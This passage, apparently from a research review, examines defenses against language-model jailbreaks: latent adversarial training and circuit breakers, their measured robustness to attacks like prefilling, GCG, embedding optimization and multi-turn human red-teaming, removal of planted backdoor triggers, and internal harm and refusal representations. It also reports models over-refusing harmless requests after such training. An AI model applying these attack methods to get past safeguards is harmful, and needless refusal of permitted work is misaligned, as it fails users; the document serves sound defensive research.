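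LAT depends somewhat less on premise 4 than RR does, because its adversary searches the network again after each update. If training blocks one route to the harmful answer, the next search can find another within the bound. RR compares activations on fixed text and doesn't search for other routes.

### LAT against attacks and triggers it did not train on

Untargeted LAT's clearest success is still against the 18 unseen image attacks. Casper and colleagues found that random disturbances of the same size did less well, so the adversary's search matters. LAT also removed hidden responses that they had planted in the classifier. Its advantage over ordinary adversarial training was large when a small added patch triggered the response, but only 1.5% when a natural feature of the picture did.

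Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on jailbreaks. These are their success rates on Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | Original model | More refusal training | Refusal training plus embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, a gradient search over text | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
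| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Very long prompt combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

None of these attacks appeared in training. Much of the protection came from the extra refusal training. That training made PAIR slightly more successful, but adding the perturbations then cut PAIR's success rate by more than three quarters. The success rate of prefilling fell by only half, perhaps because prefilling changes the reply and LAT perturbed only the request. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

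The last column doesn't separate the effect of hidden layers from that of embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a Llama-2 model with embedding perturbations alone. No attack in their main test succeeded against it more than 4.3% of the time, which left little room for latent perturbations to help. They report that adding LAT gave the best average robustness. These numbers depend heavily on the choice of judge. PAIR's success rate against the embedding-only model was 3.0% with the StrongREJECT judge and 17.7% with HarmBench's. The researchers also found ways to jailbreak their Llama-3 models by typing ordinary chat messages.

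Experiments with hidden triggers gave stronger evidence for the latent part of LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared, and retrained them without using the phrase. In one model, a score for harmlessness in the presence of the phrase rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with preference training alone, and to 2.7 with LAT added. Scores without the phrase remained similar. This resembles the factoring example that first motivated LAT, because the adversary elicited the bad behavior without finding its trigger, though it had examples of harmful answers as targets.

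Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training (LAT) removes knowledge or only hides it. They trained models, with and without LAT, to forget hazardous biology and hacking knowledge, then retrained them on two examples. Models trained without LAT regained 74.7% of the lost performance on average, and those trained with it regained 59.9%. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it came back. They say their results support the hypothesis that LAT removes the mechanisms behind harmful behavior but don't confirm it.

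### Training with fewer harmful examples

Researchers in 2026 have tried to reduce the computation LAT requires and its dependence on chosen examples of harm. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* aims to reduce the computation needed for both attack and defense during training. A related method, refusal feature adversarial training, perturbs the model by removing its refusal direction, so it doesn't need to search for a perturbation for each example.

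*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that most existing versions of LAT target a narrow set of harmful answers, so the adversary repeatedly produces similar failures. Its method keeps the inner adversary but removes the predefined answers, and the paper reports better robustness to jailbreaks without excessive refusal. The method returns to untargeted LAT, which was weak against prefilling and GCG in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. It therefore needs another way to steer its adversary toward the failures that matter.

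*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies latent adversarial training (LAT) to 66 statements from research on personality tests, with no harmful text. This is about 1/75 as many examples as standard LAT uses, and training takes minutes on one GPU. The paper reports attack success rates near zero on HarmBench for plain requests and five kinds of jailbreak, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

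Its explanation is that the states behind a stable personality overlap with those behind avoiding harm, so protecting one protects the other. If so, developers would no longer have to collect examples of the outputs they want to block, as they must for RR and targeted LAT. But low attack success rates can't establish the overlap, because LAT might make a model's existing refusals harder to disturb whatever text it trains on. In that case, training on statements about a subject unrelated to personality should work about as well.

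## How have circuit breakers fared against unseen and adaptive attacks?

Circuit breakers did very well in their first tests. Zou and colleagues measured the attack success rate on plain requests and under nine attacks. Training with representation rerouting reduced the average over these ten conditions from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Other researchers later got similarly low rates with automated attacks that send a single message. But people who chatted with the Llama-3 model over several turns got harmful answers to about half of their requests, and two attacks that researchers tuned against circuit breakers succeeded every time.

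### The original results

None of the nine attacks appeared in RR's training text. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, and people checking its verdicts, the success rates were:

| Condition | Mistral with RR | Llama-3, refusal training only | Llama-3 with RR | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
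| AutoDAN | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TAP-Transfer | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Multilingual | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Optimized input embeddings | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Shifted refusal directions | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Average | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

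Cygnet, Gray Swan AI's version of Llama-3-8B, combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Zou and some of his co-authors worked at the company.

On Llama-3, RR helped most against attacks that bypass the model's refusal. The success rate of prefilling fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, and the success rate of shifting the refusal directions fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. This is expected under the rationale for circuit breakers, because RR disrupts the internal states that produce harmful text whether or not the model would have refused first.

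The most successful attacks on Mistral used a language model to reword the request. But PAIR and TAP-Transfer succeeded far less often against RR (23.3% and 17.5%) than against R2D2, the model trained on GCG strings (59.9% and 68.7%). R2D2 did better than RR in only two conditions, one of which was GCG itself, which succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2 and 11.2% against RR.

The other was the multilingual attack, which translates each request into six languages. R2D2's rate was 4.7% and RR's was 7.3%. Most of the gap came from Thai (1.7% for R2D2 and 12.8% for RR), while RR did slightly better in Italian and Zulu. R2D2's lower rates may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. It refused 10.6% of 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, while the RR model refused 3.4% and the original Mistral refused 2.0%.

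These results are good evidence that RR protects against unseen attacks, although Zou and colleagues used stored HarmBench attacks to choose its settings.

They also tested how well probes could stop harmful answers without changing the activations. Across five conditions, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded an average of 32.6% of the time with refusal training only, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe and 3.1% with RR. On Mistral, the neural probe did slightly better than RR against optimized embeddings. So the activations contain enough information to recognize most of these attacks, at least when the attacker doesn't know about the probe.

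### What an average leaves out

An attacker who can try several attacks needs only one of them to work. Let $a_i$ be the success rate of attack $i$. If all the attacks use the same requests, the share of requests that at least one attack breaks lies between two limits:

$$\max_i a_i \;\le\; \text{share broken by at least one} \;\le\; \sum_i a_i$$

The share of requests that at least one attack breaks lies between the highest success rate of any single attack and the sum of all the attacks' rates. It equals the lower limit if the most successful attack breaks every request that any other attack breaks, and the upper limit if no two attacks break the same request. For Llama-3 with RR, the highest rate in the table is 9.6% and the ten rates add up to 38.4%, so an average of 3.8% is compatible with harmful answers to anywhere from about a tenth to over a third of the requests. For Mistral, the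 limits are 23.3% and 97.8%.

The upper limit of 38.4% may be too low, because it uses the multilingual rate of 3.5%, which is an average over six languages. The rates for the separate languages add up to 21.1%, so the upper limit rises to 56% if the attacker tries all six.

Li and colleagues measured this share directly for a different set of attacks. They ran six automated attacks on Llama-3 with RR, using 240 HarmBench requests. The attacks' success rates averaged 2.1%, ranging from 0.4% to 5.4%, but at least one attack succeeded on 8.3% of the requests, about four times the average. This is less than the sum of the six rates, 12.4%, because some attacks broke the same requests. If the same ratio held for Zou and colleagues' ten conditions, the share would be about 15%. This is a rough guess, since Zou and colleagues' tests included attacks on the embeddings and activations, which may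 break different requests.

### Harmful images and harmful actions

Zou and colleagues also applied RR to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They tested it on 133 harmful requests, each with an image. The attacker could see the model's weights and change each pixel by up to an eighth of its range. The attacker searched for changes that made the model begin its reply by agreeing.

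| Defense | Harmful answers, ordinary images | Harmful answers, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| Written instruction to refuse harmful requests | 12.0% | 96.2% |
| RR | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The written instruction worked well until someone attacked the image, but then it gave no benefit, while RR kept most of its effect. This is striking because image classifiers do badly against attackers with this much freedom, but the two tasks differ. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that circuit breakers wouldn't stop an attacker who only wants the model to mislabel a picture, because no label is harmful in itself. The attack also optimized the image only for the start of the reply, while circuit breakers can act at any later token. An attacker who optimized it for a longer stretch might have done better.

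They also extended RR to agents, which are language models that act by calling functions such as "send an email." They wrote 100 requests for harmful actions. Llama-3 made the harmful call for 58% of them, and for 82% when the attacker forced the reply to begin with a function's name. RR lowered these rates to 8% and 14%, and the model's score on a standard test of function calling rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

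When Zou and colleagues extended circuit breakers to image inputs and function calls, they added harmful examples from each setting to the training data. The results therefore show that circuit breakers can work in these settings, but not that circuit breakers trained only on chat would protect a model there. The agent test also covers only single function calls, while agents in 2026 often make long sequences of them.

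### People with a chat window

Li and colleagues' automated tests largely confirmed the original results. GCG succeeded 2.9% of the time against Llama-3 with RR, PAIR 5.4% and AutoDAN 0.4%, all close to Zou and colleagues' figures. Li and colleagues also ran three attacks that Zou and colleagues had not tried, and none succeeded more than 1.7% of the time.

The results were very different when experienced human testers chatted with the models. Li and colleagues compared RR with latent adversarial training (LAT) and with DeRTa, which trains a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer and has no loss on the activations. All three defenses started from Llama-3-8B:

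| Defense | Most successful automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The two representation-level methods did far better than DeRTa against automated attacks. RR also held up best against human attackers, but they still got harmful answers to half of the requests. A successful attack on RR took them 13.9 minutes on average.

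Lenient scoring probably did not inflate the human success rate. Li and colleagues counted a success only if the tester, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all agreed that the answer was harmful. However, a second tester could try when the first succeeded only partly, and a third could try when a reviewer rejected the result. They did not have people attack Llama-3 without an added defense, so their data don't show how much RR reduced the human success rate.

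More than 91% of the successful human attacks across the defenses took more than one turn. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations, so these attacks fall outside it. However, the rationale for circuit breakers also applies to longer conversations. If the model passes through the same internal states whenever it writes a given harmful answer, the number of earlier turns shouldn't matter. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), a later study of the Crescendo attack, examines this assumption by comparing a model's activations on the same reply after different inputs.

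Besides using conversation, the testers learned how RR behaves, which probably helped them do so well. Several told Li and colleagues that the model produced gibberish when particular words came up, so they changed their wording. One complained that even a question about what doctors do could fail once the answer mentioned disease. These are only impressions, but they suggest that RR's disruption depended partly on vocabulary. If so, RR would protect poorly against anyone who avoids those words, and it would also spoil harmless answers that contain them.

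### Attacks tuned against circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against a worst-case attack that optimizes embeddings, and reported success rates of 9.6% for Llama-3 and 15.7% for Mistral. In a 2024 re-evaluation, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler improved the attack's search and raised both rates to 100%. They used the original code and the same judge, so the difference came from the search. They also read 20 outputs for each model that the judge had scored as successful attacks, and found one that was not harmful. Among 20 outputs that the judge had scored as failures, they found three that were harmful.

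The first embedding test had therefore mostly measured the weakness of its own search, as had tests of the image defenses that looked robust until someone used a better attack. RR had made harmful answers harder to find, but the models could still produce them, which contradicts the claim that circuit breakers remove that ability.

How much an attack on input embeddings matters in practice depends on whether the attacker has the model's weights. Schwinn and Geisler agree that the threat is unrealistically strong for closed models, whose users can send only text. Anyone who downloads an open model can set its input embeddings directly, but could also remove the defense by further training.

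*Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports an attack to which this caveat does not apply. The attacker uses the model's weights and activations to search for a prompt, but the result is ordinary text that anyone could type. Thompson and Sklar write that the attack broke the RR model easily, even when they required the text to read fluently. Their summary gives no success rate.

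They also tested whether circuit breakers are specialized to the attacks in the original evaluation. They argue that all of those attacks try to force the reply to begin with a phrase of agreement. This is true of GCG and the embedding attack, but not of translating a request or shifting the refusal directions, which force no particular words. When they aimed a gradient search at a different kind of opening, the search produced a harmful answer, which they called a moderate vulnerability.

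A reader of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* objected in the comments that it chose the opening and measured success on the same single request. One of the authors replied that it was only the fourth opening he had tried. Another commenter argued that a single failure is informative about a defense's worst-case performance. One success shows that the vulnerability exists, but not how many requests it affects. The first reader was more interested in how much work a defense creates for the attacker, and would count it as a strong result if circuit breakers made GCG take four times as many runs per success.

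Attacks can also reach 100% success without using embeddings. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. With a large computing budget, they obtained harmful output from a model protected by circuit breakers on every HarmBench request they tried.

### How much of the protection is extra caution?

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing anything that sounds suspicious. Thompson and Sklar tested for this with OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that use alarming words. Llama-3 refused 4% of the requests before circuit breakers and 38.5% afterward. Yousefpour and colleagues found that the released circuit-breaker model answered only about half of another set of harmless requests.

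Zou and colleagues' own test on WildChat found a much smaller rise in refusals, from 2.2% to 6.2%. One of the post's authors repeated that test on 200 WildChat requests, got similar numbers and read the requests that at least one model had refused. He concluded that the two tests measure different things. WildChat is closer to what people normally ask, while OR-Bench concentrates on requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful, where a defense is most likely to change whether the model refuses.

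He also suspected that RR had made the model react to words such as "illegal" regardless of the rest of the request. For example, it refused to help someone with Covid who asked for treatment "without breaking the law." This fits what Li and colleagues' testers noticed. But another commenter pointed out that the RR model also refuses harmful requests that contain no alarming word, and French translations of harmful requests, so it can't be reacting only to a list of English words.

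Extra caution may explain some of RR's success against reworded requests. It's a weaker explanation for prefilling, because the attacker has already written the start of the answer, where a model that is merely more cautious would usually refuse. The author who raised the problem still called circuit breakers a major step forward, even after taking the extra refusals into account.

### Cygnet

Attacks on Cygnet had a success rate of zero in nine of the ten original conditions. Li and colleagues' testers attacked it through Gray Swan's API in July and August 2024 and succeeded on 169 of 240 requests, or 70.4%. This was a higher rate than against RR alone, although Cygnet had appeared stronger than RR in every automated test that broke RR.

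Despite the reversal, Cygnet may not be the weaker defense. Different people tested the two models, and some of those who attacked Cygnet already had practice on other defenses. But the reversal shows that a success rate of zero for eight of the nine original attacks is weak evidence of how well Cygnet holds up against determined people.

Cygnet ends the conversation in its chat window once its circuit breaker fires, but the API let users continue. The 70.4% success rate includes only answers that the testers obtained before the circuit breaker fired. They obtained another 17 afterward, which raises the rate to 77.5%.

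*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) attacked Cygnet by sending many randomly altered versions of each request and counting a success if any reply was harmful. With up to 6,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 5% of requests, far fewer than on the open RR model. This is a demanding test because even a request that worked on average once in 2,000 independent tries would have about a 95% chance of working at least once in 6,000.

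The success rate was much higher when the attacker also controlled the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The paper reports 67% in one place and 86% in another. The model began to refuse more often during the experiments, even on harmless requests, so a single success rate may not describe it well.

In 90% of the replies that the judge marked as harmful, Cygnet had printed a notice that its circuit breaker had fired. The breaker had detected the harmful text, but too late to keep the judge from counting the attack as a success. Li and colleagues' main figure would exclude anything that came after such a notice. Whether these replies should count depends on how much an attacker could learn before the model stopped. A reply that breaks off after a general introduction may be useless to the attacker. But the bookshop's customer needs only the murderer's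 name, so a breaker that fires one sentence after it has failed.

### Did RR train on attacks?

Researchers disagree about whether circuit breakers count as training against existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues put them in that category, together with two defenses against instructions that attackers hide in documents a model reads. They write that all three defenses generate adversarial examples, partly by optimization, and add them to the training data. Zou and colleagues say that their method needs no training on specific attacks. Li and colleagues agree, since they included RR in tests limited to defenses they considered attack-agnostic.

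If Nasr and colleagues are right, the attacks in the original tests may have had low success rates only because they resembled the training examples, in which case they should not be called unseen.

The training data support Zou and colleagues, because nothing in their training method fits the description of generated adversarial examples. They did not optimize the harmful text against the model they were defending or disguise the requests in it.

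One attack, prefilling, does resemble the training text for Llama-3, from which Zou and colleagues deleted the requests that came before harmful answers. In both cases, the model processes harmful text in the assistant's turn that it didn't generate. RR's success against prefilling is therefore the least surprising of its successes on Llama-3. The deletion can't explain the result on Mistral, where the researchers kept the requests and prefilling still succeeded only 4.9% of the time.

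Nasr and colleagues' broader criticism still partly applies after the correction. They argue that training on a fixed set of examples fails against adaptive attackers, and that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only if it searches for new attacks as the model changes. RR also trains on a fixed set, though of harmful outputs, and it never searches for states that its training has missed, which an attacker can find by searching.

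But searching for attacks during training hasn't solved the problem for language models either. R2D2 and LAT search throughout training, yet PAIR succeeded against R2D2 more than half the time, and Li and colleagues' testers got past LAT more often than they got past RR. Nasr and colleagues claim the benefit only for the kinds of attack that the training searches over.

### Newer attackers and larger models

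All these evaluations date from 2024 and 2025, and the circuit-breaker models whose size they report have 7 or 8 billion parameters. They don't show how well the method works on much larger models. The low rates for PAIR are probably out of date, because PAIR uses a language model to write its attacks, and language models have improved a great deal since 2024. A developer who wanted to rely on circuit breakers in 2026 would have to repeat the tests with a current attacker model.

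It is also unclear whether any developer trains a publicly available frontier model with circuit breakers or a similar method. Cygnet is the only commercial model in these evaluations that uses them. Gray Swan has not disclosed all of Cygnet's other defenses, so the results can't show how much of its protection comes from circuit breakers.

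## Is harmfulness one internal representation or many?

Representation-level training uses a sample of harmful text and depends on the model processing other harmful text in a similar way. If each kind of harm has its own internal states, the developer no longer has to anticipate every attack but still has to cover many kinds of harm in training.

Researchers have found evidence for both one representation and many, partly because they measured different things. A model may recognize that a request is harmful, refuse it, or produce the harmful content. The bookshop's assistant, for example, can recognize that a customer wants a spoiler, decline to give it, or name the murderer. One of these abilities could rely on a single process shared by all kinds of harm, while another relies on several processes.

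### Several directions can cause refusal

Refusal is the easiest of these abilities to observe. Arditi and colleagues took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests at every layer and at several token positions. Each difference was a candidate refusal direction, and they chose among the candidates by testing the effects of ablating and adding each one.

These tests show that the chosen direction can control refusal, but not that it is the only one that can. Subtracting one average from another gives a single vector for each layer and position, however many directions matter. Ablation can't show that only one direction matters either. Suppose a model refuses whenever $a + b$ is above 1, and a harmful request gives $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.6$. Removing either one stops the refusal, even though both contribute to it.

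Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions that control refusal, instead of relying on averages. They found several, and also whole cones of them. A cone is the set of all mixtures

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \alpha_2 r_2 + \dots + \alpha_k r_k, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

of a few basic directions $r_i$, and in a refusal cone each of these mixtures works as a refusal direction. They also point out that two directions at right angles need not be independent, because ablating one can change how strongly later layers express the other.

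A defense that protects only one refusal direction may therefore leave the model open to attacks that suppress refusal along another. Refusal feature adversarial training may have this weakness, since it removes a single direction during training.

### Recognizing harm and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the refusal direction is distinct from how harmful a request looks to the model, although researchers had often treated the first as a measure of the second. The standard markup around a request to a chat model puts a few fixed tokens between the last word of the request and the start of the reply. When Zhao and colleagues left out these closing tokens, the refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B. This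 suggests that processing at the closing tokens contributes to refusal, although the unfamiliar format may also have disrupted the models.

The researchers then compared activations at two positions: the last token of the request and the last of the closing tokens. At each position they averaged the activations over harmful requests that the model refused ($\mu_1$) and over harmless requests that it answered ($\mu_2$). They scored other requests by

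$$s = \cos(h, \mu_1) - \cos(h, \mu_2)$$

which is positive if the activation $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests. Requests that the model handles correctly can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because the harmful ones are also the refused ones. The model's mistakes can:

| Request | Closest group at the end of the request | Closest group at the end of the markup |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
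| Harmless, but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

So the activations at the end of the request mainly reflect whether it is harmful, and those a few tokens later mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. The refusal pattern was present in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2. The scores are averages, and Zhao and colleagues expect the real clusters to be fuzzy and overlapping, so individual requests may not follow the pattern.

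These comparisons are correlational, and a simple steering test wouldn't separate the two representations, since adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. A model that treats the request as harmful should answer "Certainly," while a push toward refusal favors "No." Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly," while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at "No." Because the two interventions lead to opposite answers, they can't both be changing the same internal variable.

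Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more alike. Training a model to refuse fraud should therefore help it refuse hate speech. But prefilling and similar attacks bypass refusal. The harmfulness representations are more robust. They hardly changed when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and some jailbreaks weakened refusal far more than they weakened these representations, though this may vary by attack. Their drawback as a training target is that they vary with the category of harm.

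### What different kinds of harm have in common

Harmfulness directions could vary across categories and still have a large part in common. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the shared part from the rest. For each of 11 categories they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that matched closely in topic and wording but differed in intent. One pair, for example, asked for a campaign advertisement that misleads voters and for one that presents a candidate accurately. Subtracting the average activation on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones gave a vector $v_c$ for category $c$. The same subtraction on 100 pairs drawn from all the categories gave a general harm vector $v_g$. The category residual is what remains of $v_c$ after removing the general part:

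$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c\cdot\hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

Two categories of harm can have dissimilar vectors and still share a component that represents general harm. Suppose fraud has the vector $(3, 4, 0)$ and weapons the vector $(3, 0, 4)$, where the first number measures general harm. Their cosine similarity is only 0.36, yet a probe that uses only the first number scores them equally. Removing the general component leaves $(0, 4, 0)$ for fraud and $(0, 0, 4)$ for weapons.

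Now suppose a developer has only fraud examples and ablates the whole fraud direction. The weapons vector becomes $(1.92, -1.44, 4)$. Its general part falls by about a third, and its weapons-specific part doesn't change. The fraud examples therefore give some protection against weapons requests, but much less than against fraud.

Park and colleagues tested whether the residuals still carry harmfulness or only the topic. They added each residual to the activations of harmless prompts and asked the models Zhao and colleagues' question about harm. The residual for hate, harassment and violence and the one for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the other five, including malware and fraud, had little or no effect. The order of the categories by effect size was nearly the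 same across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

So for malware and fraud, the signals that mark a request as harmful seem to lie mostly in the shared part, and a defense that disrupts this part may protect against them even if the training text includes few examples. Hateful and sexual content also has harmful signals of its own, so a developer would be unwise to leave it out of the training text.

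The residuals also made models refuse, but the ranking of categories varied more between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate residual raised the share of harmless prompts judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time. The residual for illegal activity raised harmful judgments by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time. This is further evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate, even within a single category.

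Park and colleagues then added a residual at one layer and tracked its effect on later layers. Most residuals moved the later activations closer to the general harm vector than random directions did, even though each residual was orthogonal to that vector at the layer where they added it. Later layers can evidently convert a category-specific signal into the general one, so the general direction could reappear after a defense removes it at a single layer. Representation rerouting goes further by trying to make the whole activation orthogonal to its original direction at two layers, but this doesn't guarantee that later layers have lost the harmful signal.

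Park and colleagues weakened the separation of harm from refusal by keeping only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. Every vector therefore contrasts refused with answered prompts as well as harmful with harmless ones. They relied on the token position, at the end of the request, to keep refusal out of the vectors. The three models are also similar in size, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

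### Early and late signs of harm

Categories of harm may also differ in the layer at which they become detectable. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, learned a separate harm direction for each layer and measured the cosine between that direction and the activation at the prompt's last token. They call the sequence of cosines across layers the prompt's harm trajectory. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trajectories of harmful prompts stayed near zero for roughly the first eight layers, then rose steadily to about 0.4 or more in the last ones. The trajectories of harmless prompts did not rise steadily.

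The shape of the trajectory depended on the type of prompt. For jailbreaks, the cosine passed a set threshold around layer 7 and rose at 83% of the steps between layers. For social stereotypes, it passed the threshold around layer 19 and rose at only 58% of the steps. If harmful answers behave like these prompts, the earlier of the two rerouting losses on Llama-3, at layer 10, would have little harmful signal to change when the harm becomes visible only at layer 19. To fix this, a developer would have to choose the layers with such harms in mind as well as add examples.

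The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of category, though, because "jailbreak" is a way of asking and "social stereotype" is a type of harm. The trajectories also use a different direction at each layer, chosen to best separate harmful from safe prompts. A rise may therefore mean that the two groups become easier to separate in later layers, without any one signal growing.

Mohammad and Bayazıt built a classifier from the trajectories. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 86.3 on F1, a measure out of 100 that balances missed harms against false alarms. In a control that replaced the harm directions with random ones, it still scored 77.2, so much of its success didn't depend on having found a harm direction. Compared with classifiers that read the text, it did worst on two benchmarks that the researchers describe as rich in implicit or context-dependent harms. On one of these, its best version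 scored 73.1 and the best text classifier scored 81.5. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that a direction learned from explicit harm fits diffuse harm badly and that such cases may need several directions.

Probes can also pick up how dangerous a request sounds. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on both the harmful and the harmless requests in XSTest. In four base models, the probes' AUC on XSTest, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier reached 0.728, so the activations contain more than alarming vocabulary. On OR-Bench, whose requests come from a different source, the probes' AUC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming requests as harmful.

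Nobody had tuned that threshold, so a developer could probably reduce false alarms by adjusting it, though the probes would then miss more harm. But if circuit breakers act on states like those the probes read, they will also disrupt many harmless answers, unless the training text includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, as X-Boundary's does.

### Producing harmful content

Recognition and refusal both concern what the model does with a request. The case for circuit breakers concerns the next step, when the model writes the harmful answer. The most direct evidence that different harms share a mechanism at this step comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for individual weights that the model needs to write harmful answers, rather than directions in its activations, and set those weights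 to zero.

They began with harmful requests from a dataset called AdvBench and collected answers from a jailbroken version of each model. Let $L$ be the loss on such an answer, which is high when the model considers the answer unlikely. Each weight $W_{ij}$ gets the score

$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

averaged over all the answers. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the loss changes by approximately $-I$. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2. The score is −0.1, and zeroing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. A negative score therefore marks a weight that helps produce the harmful answer. Weights with positive scores make harmful answers less likely, and the method leaves them alone. Many pruning methods ignore the sign, because they only need to know how much a weight matters,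 but here the sign separates the weights to remove from those to keep.

Some of the weights with strongly negative scores also do ordinary work, such as producing grammatical sentences. Orgad and colleagues therefore scored the weights a second time on ordinary instructions and answers, now ignoring the sign, since any large effect on harmless text is a reason to keep a weight. They removed the set

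$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{benign}}(p)$$

where $S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the top fraction $q$ of weights for harmful answers and $S_{\text{benign}}(p)$ the top fraction $p$ for ordinary ones. If weights A, B and C matter most for harmful answers and B also ranks high for ordinary tasks, the method prunes only A and C. The researchers chose $p$ and $q$ on separate data to lower harmfulness while keeping the model useful.

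They pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests from a different dataset, using eight kinds of jailbreak. Harmfulness scores fell sharply in every model under the main attacks (prefilling, ablating the model's refusal, and the two combined). A pruned model went back to refusing even when the attacker had written a harmful opening for it. When the researchers also ablated its refusal, it often wrote incoherent text. Circuit-breaker models break down in a similar way, although Zou and colleagues got that result by changing activations.

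Several controls support the claim that these weights are special. Pruning the weights that ranked next had no comparable effect, and neither did pruning random weights of the same size. Orgad and colleagues couldn't use the method to remove factual knowledge without damaging other abilities, so it doesn't simply remove whatever it targets. Pruning the top-ranked weights left scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests largely intact. Instruction following suffered most, because the pruned models refused too often, including on harmless questions about personal finance.

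### From malware to hate speech

To test whether harms share these weights, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights identified from one category and measured harmful output in another. They excluded examples that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when testing malware against privacy violations. Pruning weights identified from malware alone substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The effect transferred between nearly all pairs of categories. The weights identified from different categories also overlapped considerably, but their overlap with the weights for a trivia task was close to zero.

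This is the most encouraging result in this area for a defense trained on a limited sample. Malware and hate speech have almost no content in common, so the weights they share can't mainly encode a topic. If training can change those weights, examples from one category of harm should also weaken the model's ability to produce categories that weren't in the training data.

Orgad and colleagues found a limit to this sharing when they studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as poor medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated requests. Emergent misalignment also depended on a small set of weights, which overlapped substantially across medical, financial and sports advice. But pruning the weights used for harmful answers didn't prevent it. Complying with harmful requests and behaving badly more broadly therefore seem to rely on different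 weights, so a defense trained on examples of the first may do little against the second.

Producing harmful content is also separate from understanding it. The pruned models could still detect harmful requests and explain their risks. They sometimes refused to do so, but complied when the researchers wrote the start of the reply. Pruning the weights for either refusal or harmful production left the other intact. Refusal depended on a short run of neighboring layers, while harmful production was spread more widely. Training on activations at one or two layers may therefore change refusal more completely than harmful production.

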